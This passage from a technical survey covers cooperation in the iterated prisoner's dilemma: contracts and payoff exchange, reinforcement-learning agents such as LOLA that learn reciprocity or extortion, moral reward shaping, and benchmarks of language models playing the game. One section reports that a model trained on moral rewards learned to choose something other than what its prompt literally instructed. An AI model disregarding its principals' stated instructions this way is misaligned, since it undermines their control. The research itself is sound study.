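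A wrong ruling can still help because the players need to agree on what happened more than they need the record to be true. Arbitration turns their disagreement into the easier problem of making up for a mistake that both acknowledge. But an arbitrator who often excuses real defections would also help players who defect occasionally and pass it off as error. The software includes such "sneaky" strategies and lets researchers set the rate of each kind of wrong ruling separately. Ross and colleagues consider it an open question which strategies people use when they can call an arbitrator.

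### Removing defection, fining it or paying for cooperation

All of these methods can produce mutual cooperation on the 9, 6, 3, 0 table, but they differ in who pays and in what happens after an accident. One further method, from Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), is for the players to agree before the game to exchange a share of their payoffs. Here the fine and the bonus are both 4 points, just enough in whole points to make cooperation dominant, and the fine applies to every defection:

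| Institution | Payoffs if both cooperate | Payoffs if only Row defects, by accident | Outside money needed if both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 6 | 9, 0 | None |
| Defection removed | 6, 6 | Cannot happen | None |
| Fine of 4 for defecting | 6, 6 | 5, 0 | None |
| Bonus of 4 for cooperating | 10, 10 | 9, 4 | 8 per round |
| 40% of payoffs exchanged | 6, 6 | 5.4, 3.6 | None |

Removing defection is the most reliable approach, but someone must control the players' moves. A player could also give up defection voluntarily. Willis and colleagues discuss earlier work on this idea, called disarmament, and note that it can't resolve every dilemma. If Row alone gave up defection here, Column would still defect and Row would get 0, so Row needs a commitment from Column in return.

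A fine costs nothing while everyone obeys, but players must believe it will be enforced. A bonus costs its sponsor most when everyone cooperates. Each player needs a bonus of more than 3 points to cooperate, so the sponsor must pay more than 6 points a round when both do. Mutual cooperation produces only 6 more points than mutual defection, so an outside sponsor would spend more than their cooperation adds.

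The exchange of payoffs needs no sponsor. If each player keeps a share s and gives the rest to the other, Row's payoff becomes

s × (Row's original payoff) + (1 − s) × (Column's original payoff).

In this table, Row loses 3 points by cooperating, and Column gains 6. If each player keeps a share s of their own payoff and gives the rest to the other, Row bears 3s of the cost and receives 6(1 − s) of the benefit. Cooperation is therefore dominant if 6(1 − s) > 3s, or s < 2/3. Each player must give away more than a third of their payoff, and at exactly a third they are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each still ends up with 6.

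The flat tax that Sierra and colleagues studied also took a third of every payoff, but it left the dilemma unchanged because the money disappeared. If each player instead gives slightly more than a third of their payoff to the other, the dilemma is removed, because each player then gains when the other does.

Willis and colleagues use the term "symmetrical self-interest level" for the upper limit on the share that players can keep. In their own prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 3, so the level is 3/4. With Axelrod's tournament payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it would be 3/5, so players would have to give away a larger share than on the 9, 6, 3, 0 table. Researchers can therefore use the level to compare how hard different dilemmas are to resolve by sharing. The level stays the same if the game lasts a known number of rounds, because backward induction applies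 to each round separately.

Larger groups may need to share much more. Suppose cooperation still costs a player 3 but its benefit of 6 is divided equally among everyone else. For cooperation to be dominant among n players, each must keep less than 2/(n + 1) of their payoff, so three players must each give away more than half and ten players more than 82%. Group size doesn't matter if each player's cooperation benefits only one neighbour in a ring. Cooperation is then dominant if everyone gives just over a third of their payoff to the neighbour who can help them. Willis and colleagues provide an algorithm for finding the share that players can keep under the best such arrangement, which they call the general self-interest level.

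They prefer transfers to norms because strangers can use them in a single round, without shared expectations or a reputation. Selfish agents may also punish cooperators to stop them from succeeding. A transfer contract has the further advantage over a fine that it requires people to observe payoffs but not to judge anyone's conduct.

The contract still has to bind the players. With a 40% exchange, a player who has just earned 9 by defecting owes the other player 3.6 and would be better off keeping it. Willis and colleagues suggest enforcing the exchange with legal contracts, smart contracts that transfer money automatically, or programs that play on the agents' behalf and can inspect one another before the game. Without these, the players need a reason to keep their promises, and giving them one may be no easier than giving them a reason to cooperate.

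## Agents that learn to cooperate

A designer who cannot bind the players to a contract may still be able to choose how they learn. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different moves, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually favours the moves that have earned more. The obvious reward in the iterated prisoner's dilemma is the player's own points. But two agents that learn this way usually end up defecting in every round, even if they care enough about later rounds for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Researchers have responded by changing either the way the agents learn or the reward.

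### Why independent learners defect

Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in situation s. After each round it moves that estimate slightly towards what happened:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [reward + γ × (best Q in the next situation) − old Q(s, a)].

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) used this rule in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, with a learning rate α of 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.9. A situation is the pair of moves in the previous round, and every estimate starts at 0. Their payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 are those of the 9, 6, 3, 0 game divided by 3, plus 1.

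Suppose Alice defects while Bob cooperates. With payoffs of 9, 6, 3 and 0, her estimate for defecting rises from 0 to 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. If she had cooperated, her estimate for cooperating would have risen to 0.06. If Bob had defected, her estimate would have been 0.03 for defecting or 0 for cooperating. The estimate for defecting is 0.03 higher whatever Bob does.

The γ term could in principle correct this, because it counts how a move affects later rounds. But early in training both agents choose almost at random, so Bob's next move doesn't depend on Alice's last one. Alice correctly estimates that defecting earns her 3 more and doesn't reduce her later payoffs, and Bob estimates the same. As they stop experimenting, both defect, and either would then lose 3 by cooperating. Each agent treated the other as part of a fixed environment, although the other was also learning. Their discount factor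 of 0.9 is well above the 1/2 that grim trigger needs, so impatience doesn't explain the defection.

### Anticipating the partner's learning

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed an early remedy, known as LOLA. A naive learner changes its strategy to increase its own reward, assuming that its partner's strategy stays the same. LOLA adds a correction for how that change would alter the partner's next learning step, and how the altered step would affect the learner's reward.

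A small example shows the effect. Let Alice cooperate with probability a after Bob has cooperated and with probability b after he has defected, while Bob cooperates with probability q whatever she does. Over a long match Alice cooperates at the rate p = aq + b(1 − q), and the average payoffs are

Alice: 3 − 3p + 6q
Bob: 3 − 3q + 6p.

Start with a, b and q all at 1/2. Raising either a or b makes Alice cooperate more, which lowers her average by 1.5 points per unit of change, so a naive Alice reduces both and drifts towards permanent defection. But Bob's average changes by 6(a − b) − 3 points per unit of q. He therefore learns to cooperate if a exceeds b by more than 1/2, and his cooperation is worth 6 points per unit to Alice at the starting point. If Bob's next step is 0.1 times his own slope, Alice's correction is 6 × 6 × 0.1 = 3.6 for a and −3.6 for b:

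| Alice's probability of cooperating | Naive slope | LOLA correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Bob cooperates (a) | −1.5 | +3.6 | +2.1 |
| After Bob defects (b) | −1.5 | −3.6 | −5.1 |

Alice becomes more likely to return cooperation and less likely to forgive defection, which moves her towards tit for tat. The correction works only because her moves can depend on Bob's. If they could not, the correction would be zero on this table, because Bob gains 3 by defecting however often she cooperates.

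Foerster and colleagues gave both agents strategies with one round of memory and ran 50 training runs. Their payoffs were also the 9, 6, 3, 0 game in other units, so we have converted their scores. Pairs of LOLA agents played tit for tat 81.0% of the time and averaged 5.82 points a round, compared with 20.8% and 3.06 for naive pairs. The 20.8% probably comes from permanent defectors, which make the same move as tit for tat after a round of mutual defection. That is one of the five situations a player can face, counting the opening. If a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated throughout, the naive average would have been 3.6, not 3.06. When the agents had to estimate the slopes from sampled games, LOLA pairs played tit for tat 66.4% of the time and averaged 5.49.

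LOLA also paid off for an agent that adopted it alone. In a separate comparison, the agent in each row averaged:

| | Partner learns naively | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | 3.03 | 4.38 |
| **LOLA** | 5.16 | 5.88 |

An agent that went one step further, by assuming its partner was using LOLA, scored 5.49 against a LOLA agent, which is worse than another LOLA agent would have done. This is encouraging, though it covers only a few learning rules. A larger limitation is that the basic version of LOLA has direct access to the partner's strategy. In a more complex game about collecting coins, agents with that access took coins of their own colour, the cooperative choice, about 80% of the time. Agents that had to infer the partner's strategy from its behaviour took them about 60% of the time.

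### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, removed the need for access to the partner's internal workings. Their agent plays a series of games against the same partner and treats the series as one long game. A naive partner adjusts its strategy between games, so the agent can observe how the partner's behaviour changes and learn by trial and error which of its own moves change that behaviour favourably.

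A naive partner learns from a batch of games played in parallel, so any one move only slightly influences its next adjustment. The new learning rule adds up these small influences across the batch. An earlier method that put too much weight on the current game led the same kind of agent into mutual defection.

Against naive learners, the new agents learned extortion much like that of Press and Dyson. When two of the new agents met, both moved towards cooperation. Two fixed extortioners are stuck with 3 points a round, but agents that are still learning can respond to the pressure each puts on the other.

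Learning-aware agents cooperated with one another only when their training group also included naive agents, whom they extorted. Groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because no agent could watch a partner learn and so see that reciprocity changes what a partner does later.

Meulemans and colleagues used this to explain why LOLA works. A LOLA agent models its partner as a naive learner that takes some number of learning steps. If that number is small, the model stays close to the real partner, which is also trying to shape the agent, and the two agents cooperate. If it is large, the modeled partner is easier to shape than the real one, so the agents try to extort each other and both earn little.

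### Adapting within one game

Modern sequence models can adjust to a partner during a game by conditioning on what has happened so far, without changing their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that in-context learning can replace the naive learners that the earlier method required.

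Their agents were small recurrent neural networks that played games of 100 rounds. The payoffs were again the standard ones, expressed in other units. Each agent played half its training games against another learner and half against a randomly generated memory-one strategy, without being told which kind of partner it had. The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two learning algorithms, each run with ten random seeds.

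Two variations ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents trained only against another learner. In the other, they kept the varied partners, but at the start of the game they received either a description of the partner's random strategy or a signal that the partner was a learner. An agent with that information does not have to infer from the partner's moves how to respond, so the partner has less opportunity to influence it.

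Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages. First, they trained an agent against random strategies only, and it learned to find a good reply within a game. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, averaging about 5.7 points a round under one algorithm and 6.8 under the other. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other, and both moved towards cooperation. These results support the proposed mechanism, although under the second algorithm some of these pairs later fell back into defection.

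Every game had a fixed length, so backward induction would predict defection. Weis and colleagues considered 100 rounds long enough for networks of this size to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable agent might not behave this way. They suggest that the approach could scale to large language models, which already learn in context and train on varied material. They also cite two 2025 studies, by Piche and colleagues and by Segura and colleagues, that apply opponent shaping directly to language models.

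### Building a norm or value into the reward

All of these agents cared only about their own points. Tennant and colleagues kept ordinary Q-learning and changed the reward instead. Four of their rewards, converted to the 9, 6, 3, 0 table where they depend on the payoffs, are:

| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Penalty | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
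| Joint payoff | Both players' points added together: 12, 9 or 6 |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between the two payoffs) / (their sum): 1 if the moves match, 0 if they don't |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

The equality reward is calculated separately for each round, whereas Montes and Sierra calculated their equality scores from running totals. It is also the only one of the four rewards that a change of units distorts. For example, with payoffs of 4 and 1 instead of 9 and 0, an unequal round scores 0.4.

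Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds, and Tennant and colleagues repeated this 100 times. They also included a selfish agent that learned from its own points. By the end, the pairs behaved as follows:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Selfish with selfish or equality | Both defect |
| Selfish with penalty, joint payoff or kindness | The selfish agent exploits the other in every run |
| Penalty, joint payoff and kindness, in any pairing | Both cooperate |
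| Equality with equality | Both defect in half the runs |
| Equality with penalty, joint payoff or kindness | The equality agent exploits the other in 15–20% of runs |

The joint-payoff agent cooperates even with a permanent defector because cooperating raises the pair's total from 6 to 9, although the agent itself earns nothing. The kindness agent ignores its partner.

It is harder to explain why the permanent defector exploited the penalty agent in every run. The norm forbids defecting only against a partner who has just cooperated, so it gives the agent no reason to keep cooperating with a permanent defector. Both moves then have a learned value of exactly 0, the starting value of all the estimates. The program therefore probably settles ties in favour of cooperation. If it settled them in favour of defection, the same norm would protect the agent.

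Like Montes and Sierra's score, the equality reward favours matching the partner, so the equality agent defends itself against a selfish partner but can also settle into mutual defection with another equality agent. It sometimes exploited cooperative partners because of slow learning, but this faded in longer runs. Within 10,000 rounds, it therefore produced less equality than the other moral agents did.

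Tennant and colleagues also tried an agent that gave equality and kindness the same weight, with the kindness reward scaled down to 1. It was as easy to exploit as the pure kindness agent. With their payoffs, cooperating with a defector scores 0.7 and defecting against one scores 0.5. On the 9, 6, 3, 0 table both would score 0.5, so even this result depends on the scale of the payoffs.

### Has the designer simply paid for cooperation?

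One objection is that these agents cooperate because someone rewarded them for it. Under the joint-payoff reward, an agent gets 3 more for cooperating than for defecting, whatever its partner does. Cooperation between two such agents therefore shows little more than that Q-learning can find a dominant move.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* that designing such rewards by hand takes a lot of expertise. Their method instead adjusts each learning step to account for both the group's total and the individual agents' interests. They tested it on social dilemmas other than the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The method may save labour, but the designer still has to specify that the group's total matters. This objection applies less to learning-aware agents, which seek only their own points, although the designer still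 chooses the partners they train with.

The objection is weaker once the agents meet partners with different rewards. Crawford and Ostrom's analysis of guilt already implied that a player without an internal reason to cooperate would exploit a player who had one. The pairings above confirm this for learning agents, but they could not show what happens when agents choose their partners.

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* tested this in populations of 16. Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each of eight other types, some of which sought inequality or a low joint payoff. Before playing, an agent saw everyone's last move and picked a partner. After 30,000 episodes, about 70% of players cooperated when the most common type was joint-payoff or kindness agents, and about 60% when it was penalty agents.

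The penalty agents cooperated almost all the time, but they picked aggressive partners, who then exploited them. Their reward probably encouraged this. Agents made a random move 5% of the time, and a random defection brought a penalty only if the partner had last cooperated, so choosing a known defector removed any risk of the penalty. Tests in fixed pairs, where agents can't choose their partners, would not have revealed this problem.

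Selfish agents mostly defected in these populations. They cooperated most, close to 40% of the time, when equality agents were in the majority. The paper attributes this to the equality agents, which cooperated about as often. But a selfish player has no reason to cooperate just because its partners often do, so the choice of partners or some form of reciprocity must have mattered too. When joint-payoff agents were in the majority, selfish agents' cooperation fell to about 10% in the second half of training.

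### Training a language model on the game

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) applied the same rewards to Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model with about two billion parameters. The prompt contained a payoff table and the previous round's moves, with the two actions labelled "action1" and "action2" and no mention of the game's name. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, so cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 point and raised the partner's by 3. This dilemma is easier than the one with payoffs of 9, 6, 3 and 0, where the partner gains only twice what the cooperator gives up.

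The model played against tit for tat or against another copy in training. After every few rounds, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm made the better-rewarded answers more likely, while a further term kept the model close to its original behaviour. Training lasted 1,000 such updates, with five random seeds for each reward. Against tit for tat, the results were:

| Reward | Behaviour after training |
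|---|---|
| Own points | Defects nearly always |
| Penalty of 3 for defecting on a cooperator | Almost never breaks the norm, and mostly cooperates |
| Joint payoff | Cooperates |
| Own points with the penalty | Cooperates about half the time, but avoids defecting on a cooperator |

The instruction in the prompt was to choose the action that would score the most points, so training on the moral rewards taught the model to choose something other than what it was literally told to.

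Tennant and colleagues describe the selfish model's defection as a Nash equilibrium against tit for tat. But a patient player should cooperate with tit for tat, which would earn it 3 points a round instead of 1. The model probably defected because training rewarded each answer only for its own round, ignoring later losses. This would also explain the result with the combined reward. Defecting gains 1 point in a single round, but the penalty turns this into a loss of 2 if the partner has just cooperated, so the best policy is tit for tat. On the 9, 6, 3, 0 table, the penalty would have to exceed 3 to have the same effect.

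Moral training could also partly undo selfish training. When the researchers switched a model from a selfish reward to a moral one halfway through training, it cooperated less by the end than a model trained on the moral reward throughout, but the two models behaved similarly in later tests.

### What carried over to other games

To check whether the models had only learned to favour one answer, Tennant and colleagues tested them on four other games with new action names, against a partner that moved at random. The model trained with the penalty still almost never defected after its partner cooperated, and it mostly defected after its partner defected. Always cooperating would also have satisfied the norm, so this is some evidence that the model was responding to the partner's move.

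The joint-payoff model did less well. It cooperated in essentially every situation, even in a game where mutual cooperation gives the pair 2 points and mutual defection gives them 8. It had carried over the habit of cooperating but not the aim of raising the joint payoff.

Further tests suggest that the wording and layout of the prompt strongly affected the models' choices. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish model appeared highly moral because it kept choosing the word that used to mean defection. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. Describing the payoffs in sentences made little difference, but the models' choices moved closer to random when the prompt gave no payoffs at all. The successful transfer to new action names could also reflect the order of the names, since "action3" comes before "action4"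 just as "action1" comes before "action2".

*MoralReason* (2025) similarly argues that the training and test games were too alike, and the training too long, to establish that the model had generalised. It also objects that the training shaped only the final answer, and proposes training the model's moral reasoning as well. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained a larger model, GPT-4o, to reproduce the calculated best decisions of a selfish player and of a morally motivated one in a version of the dilemma where the players move in turn. The objection about rewarding cooperation applies even more strongly here, because the model is given the correct moves and does not have to discover them. Such training needs a test in unfamiliar situations even more than training by reward does.

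Outside a laboratory game, a joint-payoff reward may be hard to calculate because it requires knowing what the partner received. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) addresses this problem with social rewards that do not depend on observing what others earn. For now, the penalty is more practical because it requires only a record of the partner's last move, but someone still has to decide which of the partner's actions count as cooperation.

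## Language models as players

Most experiments take a language model as its developer released it, describe the game in a prompt and record the model's choices. These experiments show how a model plays without special training, but the results also depend on how the researchers write the prompt. Tennant and colleagues instead trained a language model on the game by rewarding its moves.

### How a test is run

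A language model keeps no memory of the game between requests, so each prompt has to contain everything it needs. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts with three parts. The first part explains in words that the model will play ten rounds with the same player, and how many points each pair of choices gives the two players. The second lists both players' moves and points in the earlier rounds. The third is a question about which option the model chooses. A program adds each answer to the history and sends each model a longer prompt for the next round, so ten rounds between two models take twenty prompts. The moves are called Option J and Option F because the words "cooperate" and "defect" might themselves affect a model's choice.

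Small decisions in this procedure can change the result. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, an open model from Meta, play 100 rounds against a permanent defector. When the prompt contained the full history, the model switched to defection within about ten rounds but gradually returned to cooperating, and did so almost every time after round 50. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, the model kept defecting. They used the ten-round history from then on because it led to the sensible response. They also quizzed the models about the payoffs, past moves and running totals, and revised the prompt until most answers were right. These steps make it less likely that a strange move comes from misreading the game, but they also bias the test towards competent play.

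Some researchers ask a model only for its move, while others let it reason first, and this choice can also affect how often it cooperates. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared the two methods using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It cooperated in every round when it answered directly, but an instruction to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 percentage points.

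Models usually choose with some randomness, so one game is weak evidence of how a model plays. Fontana and colleagues repeated each game 100 times, and Bin Tareaf ran 30 games per model for the main comparison. Other studies ran each condition once. The same cooperation rate also means different things depending on how the game ends, because backward induction applies if the prompt announces ten rounds but not if each round may be the last.

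### Results from older models

Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3, Claude 2 and Llama 2 with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. Two copies of GPT-4 cooperated with each other in all ten rounds. GPT-4 also played a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then defected for the rest of the game, and earned 90 points. It would have earned 72 if it had forgiven the program and kept cooperating.

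The paper calls GPT-4 unforgiving and selfish. "Unforgiving" fits, since these are the moves of grim trigger, but "selfish" fits less well. Against a program that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds, including the announced last one, and earned 80 points, although defecting every time would have earned it 100. When the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected throughout. When they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, it started to cooperate again after a defection.

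In the same study, 195 people also played against GPT-4. In one version, the model had to predict the person's move before choosing its own. This slightly increased mutual cooperation and made people more likely to think they were playing a human, but it didn't change their scores.

Fontana and colleagues matched Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 with opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 mostly cooperated once the opponent cooperated more than about 70% of the time. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated, in which case it nearly always cooperated too. Grim trigger would produce the same jump, so the jump is not clear evidence that the model was calculating. If an opponent cooperates 90% of the time, its first defection comes after about ten rounds, and grim trigger then defects for the remaining ninety rounds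 of a 100-round game.

Fontana and colleagues' claim, made in their title, that the models are nicer than people is hard to assess. Their human figures come from earlier experiments in which people played other people, who could respond to them, whereas the models played random opponents. A random opponent's moves don't depend on what the player does, so cooperating with it can only lower the player's score. A model's generosity towards such an opponent may be niceness or a failure to detect this.

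Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put models into evolutionary tournaments with ten classic strategies, including tit for tat and grim trigger. Each tournament began with two copies of every player. After each of the first four phases, players with above-average scores could gain copies and those with below-average scores could lose them. The payoffs were Axelrod's 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prompt gave the chance that the match would end after each round. For the two newer models, the cooperation rates were:

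| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 1/2. Gemini's behaviour changed in line with this threshold. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating when the chance of another round was too low to justify it, and it died out after two phases, while Gemini grew to two thirds of the population.

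However, its rise from 87% to 96% does not mean that it became more trusting. When three matches in four end after a single round, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, and a player that opens by cooperating has few chances to retaliate.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also stress that the models almost always survived. Survival is weak evidence of skill here, because the tournament rounded the number of copies of each strategy. A strategy with two copies had to score roughly 12% above average to gain a third copy, or 13% below average to lose one. In one tournament no population changed, so even the player that moved at random survived. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each condition only once.

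### Results from 2026

Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the scores above are mainly of historical interest. The widest recent comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), covers 25 models from seven developers, up to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing 38 games. The prompts follow the format of Akata and colleagues, with the number of rounds announced and the option letters varied at random.

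Cooperation ranged from 1.5% of moves for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates pool ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three games in which a group pays into a shared fund, so they don't measure cooperation in the dilemma alone. The models also faced different opponents, and a model that reciprocates will look more cooperative if it meets more cooperators. The largest models played only against fixed programs, once per combination, while the smaller ones also played one another.

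Its response to the partner's last move is therefore more informative than its total:

| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects | Cooperates in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 4.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1.0% | Under 3% |

Affonso calls Gemini 3 Pro a grudge-holder that resembles grim trigger, because it rarely cooperates right after its partner defects. But tit for tat never does so either. To tell which strategy the model is following, we would need to know what it does when a partner who once defected cooperates again. Akata and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.

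The models differ more clearly in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round nine but never in round ten. Affonso links this to the theory of Kreps and colleagues, in which players build a reputation for cooperating and exploit it at the end. There is also a simpler explanation, since defecting only in the last round is the best reply to tit for tat.

Affonso suggests that cooperation may have become a value in its own right for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's 57% cooperation rate in last rounds could also come from reciprocity that ignores the ending. A player that kept responding at the rates in the table would cooperate that often if its partners had cooperated in about 59% of the rounds before. Affonso grants that the models may not be inclined to apply backward induction.

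Cooperation also changed between model generations, falling from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini but rising from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Size matters too, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. A firm that upgraded from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see the defection rate nearly double, from 50% to 94%, not rise 33-fold as Affonso warns. Affonso is still right that an upgrade can change how a model behaves, and for the same reason the rates in this table are a poor guide to models released since.

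Researchers can ask a model to describe a complete strategy in words, rather than choose one move at a time, and then turn the description into a program. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) did this with four recent models and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. This method shows what a model would do in situations that may never come up in play, but the strategies may also depend more on what the model's training data contained about famous strategies.

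Open models that run on ordinary hardware do not play any more like people. Bin Tareaf had twelve of them play ten rounds, and none fell within the 20% to 50% cooperation typical of human experiments. Ten cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two at most 7%. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told models that their partner would change from round to round. People in that situation cooperated 28.5% of the time, but several models exceeded 80%.

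*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025), however, reports that suitably calibrated models reproduced people's average behaviour without being given personalities. Even a good match of averages can mislead. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared nine open models with people in a large experiment on networks of players, and found that models could resemble people as a group without resembling them individually.

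### Strategy, recall or politeness

A model may cooperate because it has worked out that cooperation earns a higher score, because it is repeating what it has read about a famous game, or because developers trained it to be agreeable. Researchers can try to separate these explanations by changing how the game looks while keeping the incentives the same, which should make no difference to a player that reasons about incentives. They can also change the incentives and see whether the model's choices change.

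Some models' choices change sharply when the prompt presents the same information differently. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two actions, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. Neither a strategy nor a moral commitment would explain these drops. Across several games, changes in presentation had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to the content, such as a new personality or a moral description of the moves, had a significant effect in 56 of 111.

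Other results held up better. Akata and colleagues relabelled GPT-4's options, reordered them, replaced points with dollars or coins and told two different cover stories. The model remained unforgiving in nearly all versions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) turned the rules of a group contribution game into a story, and a cooperative Llama model gave 94% of its tokens either way, although the story version was run only once. Since some models are robust and others are not, researchers need to check each model they use. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for such checks and demonstrates one by separately varying the description of the game and the format of the history.

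The size of the payoffs can also affect how language models play. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied every payoff by the same factor, which in theory leaves the game unchanged. Cooperation shifted by as much as 64 percentage points, rising in some models and falling in others. This makes experiments with different payoffs hard to compare. A game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 differs only in units from one with payoffs of 9, 6, 3 and 0. For a learning algorithm we can convert the scores, but we can't assume that a language model would behave the same way in both games.

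Language models tend to cooperate more when a dilemma is presented as a story with moral stakes than as a table of numbers. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) presented 14 models with dilemmas in realistic settings, then added explicit payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a related game, adding payoffs raised the share of choices that matched a Nash equilibrium by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share that was best for the group by 10.6. In 490 one-shot dilemmas that contained only payoffs, the vast majority of models defected. If trained politeness explains the cooperation in the stories, its effect depends on whether the prompt looks like a situation involving people or an exercise in game theory.

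How a model responds to changed incentives gives more direct evidence of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed one such test when it stopped cooperating in very short matches. GPT-4 did not pass, since it played the same way whatever the chance of another round. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that changing the length of the game and adding random play make memorised answers useless, and that the nearly 32,000 explanations the models wrote show them reasoning about the ending and the opponent. However, their prompt used the letters C and D and the best-known payoffs in the literature, and textbooks on the subject teach that a short future favours defection. Gemini clearly used the stated probability, but the experiment doesn't show whether it worked out the principle or remembered it.

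A better test changes the game so that the remembered answer is wrong. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or gets nothing. People often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, a player who rejected an offer was guaranteed 40 points, so a player should reject anything less. Of the twelve models, only the one trained to reason adjusted its threshold correctly. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which is close to the human threshold but loses points under the new rules. Three models never developed a clear threshold. One of them, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40, which reflects neither recall of the human result nor strategy.

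Bin Tareaf also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperation was always the better move. In a related check, three of ten models defected in the final round when the ending gave them no reason to. Those models may have learned that players defect at the end but not connected this to the payoffs.

### Values, sanctions and contracts

The simplest way to give a model a value is to describe it in the prompt. Phelps and Russell (2025) tried assigning roles to GPT-3.5. In a later experiment by Bin Tareaf, Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round without an assigned personality, but never cooperated when given a self-interested one. The incentives had not changed, so these models were following the description. But the payoff-scaling study found that a personality's effect depends on the size of the payoffs, so the same description may produce different behaviour in another version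 of the game.

Another way to control how models play is to change the institution, or set of rules, around the game. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with six models, which they told to maximise their own points: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and three other dilemmas. In single games with no institution, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time.

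The effects of two of the institutions are easy to work out on the 9, 6, 3, 0 table. One is a mediator that players can let move for them. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 6, while refusing and defecting earns 3. If the other player refuses, delegating earns the same as defecting. A selfish player therefore never does worse by delegating.

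The other is a contract that moves points between the players. If a lone defector has to give the cooperator 4 points, the defector ends up with 5 and the cooperator with 4. Cooperating then earns 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 4 instead of 3 against a defector, so it is better either way. Like the exchange of payoffs that Willis and colleagues proposed, the contract needs no outside money but has to be binding.

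Tewolde and colleagues did not hand the models a suitable mediator or contract. Each model proposed one, the players voted, and they then played under the winner. The scores below average all four dilemmas, with 0 for universal defection and 1 for full cooperation. The last column shows what happened after a simulation in which better-scoring models became more common:

| Institution | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
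|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their recent record | 0.32 | Not measured |
| New partners, with their record and their partners' records | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

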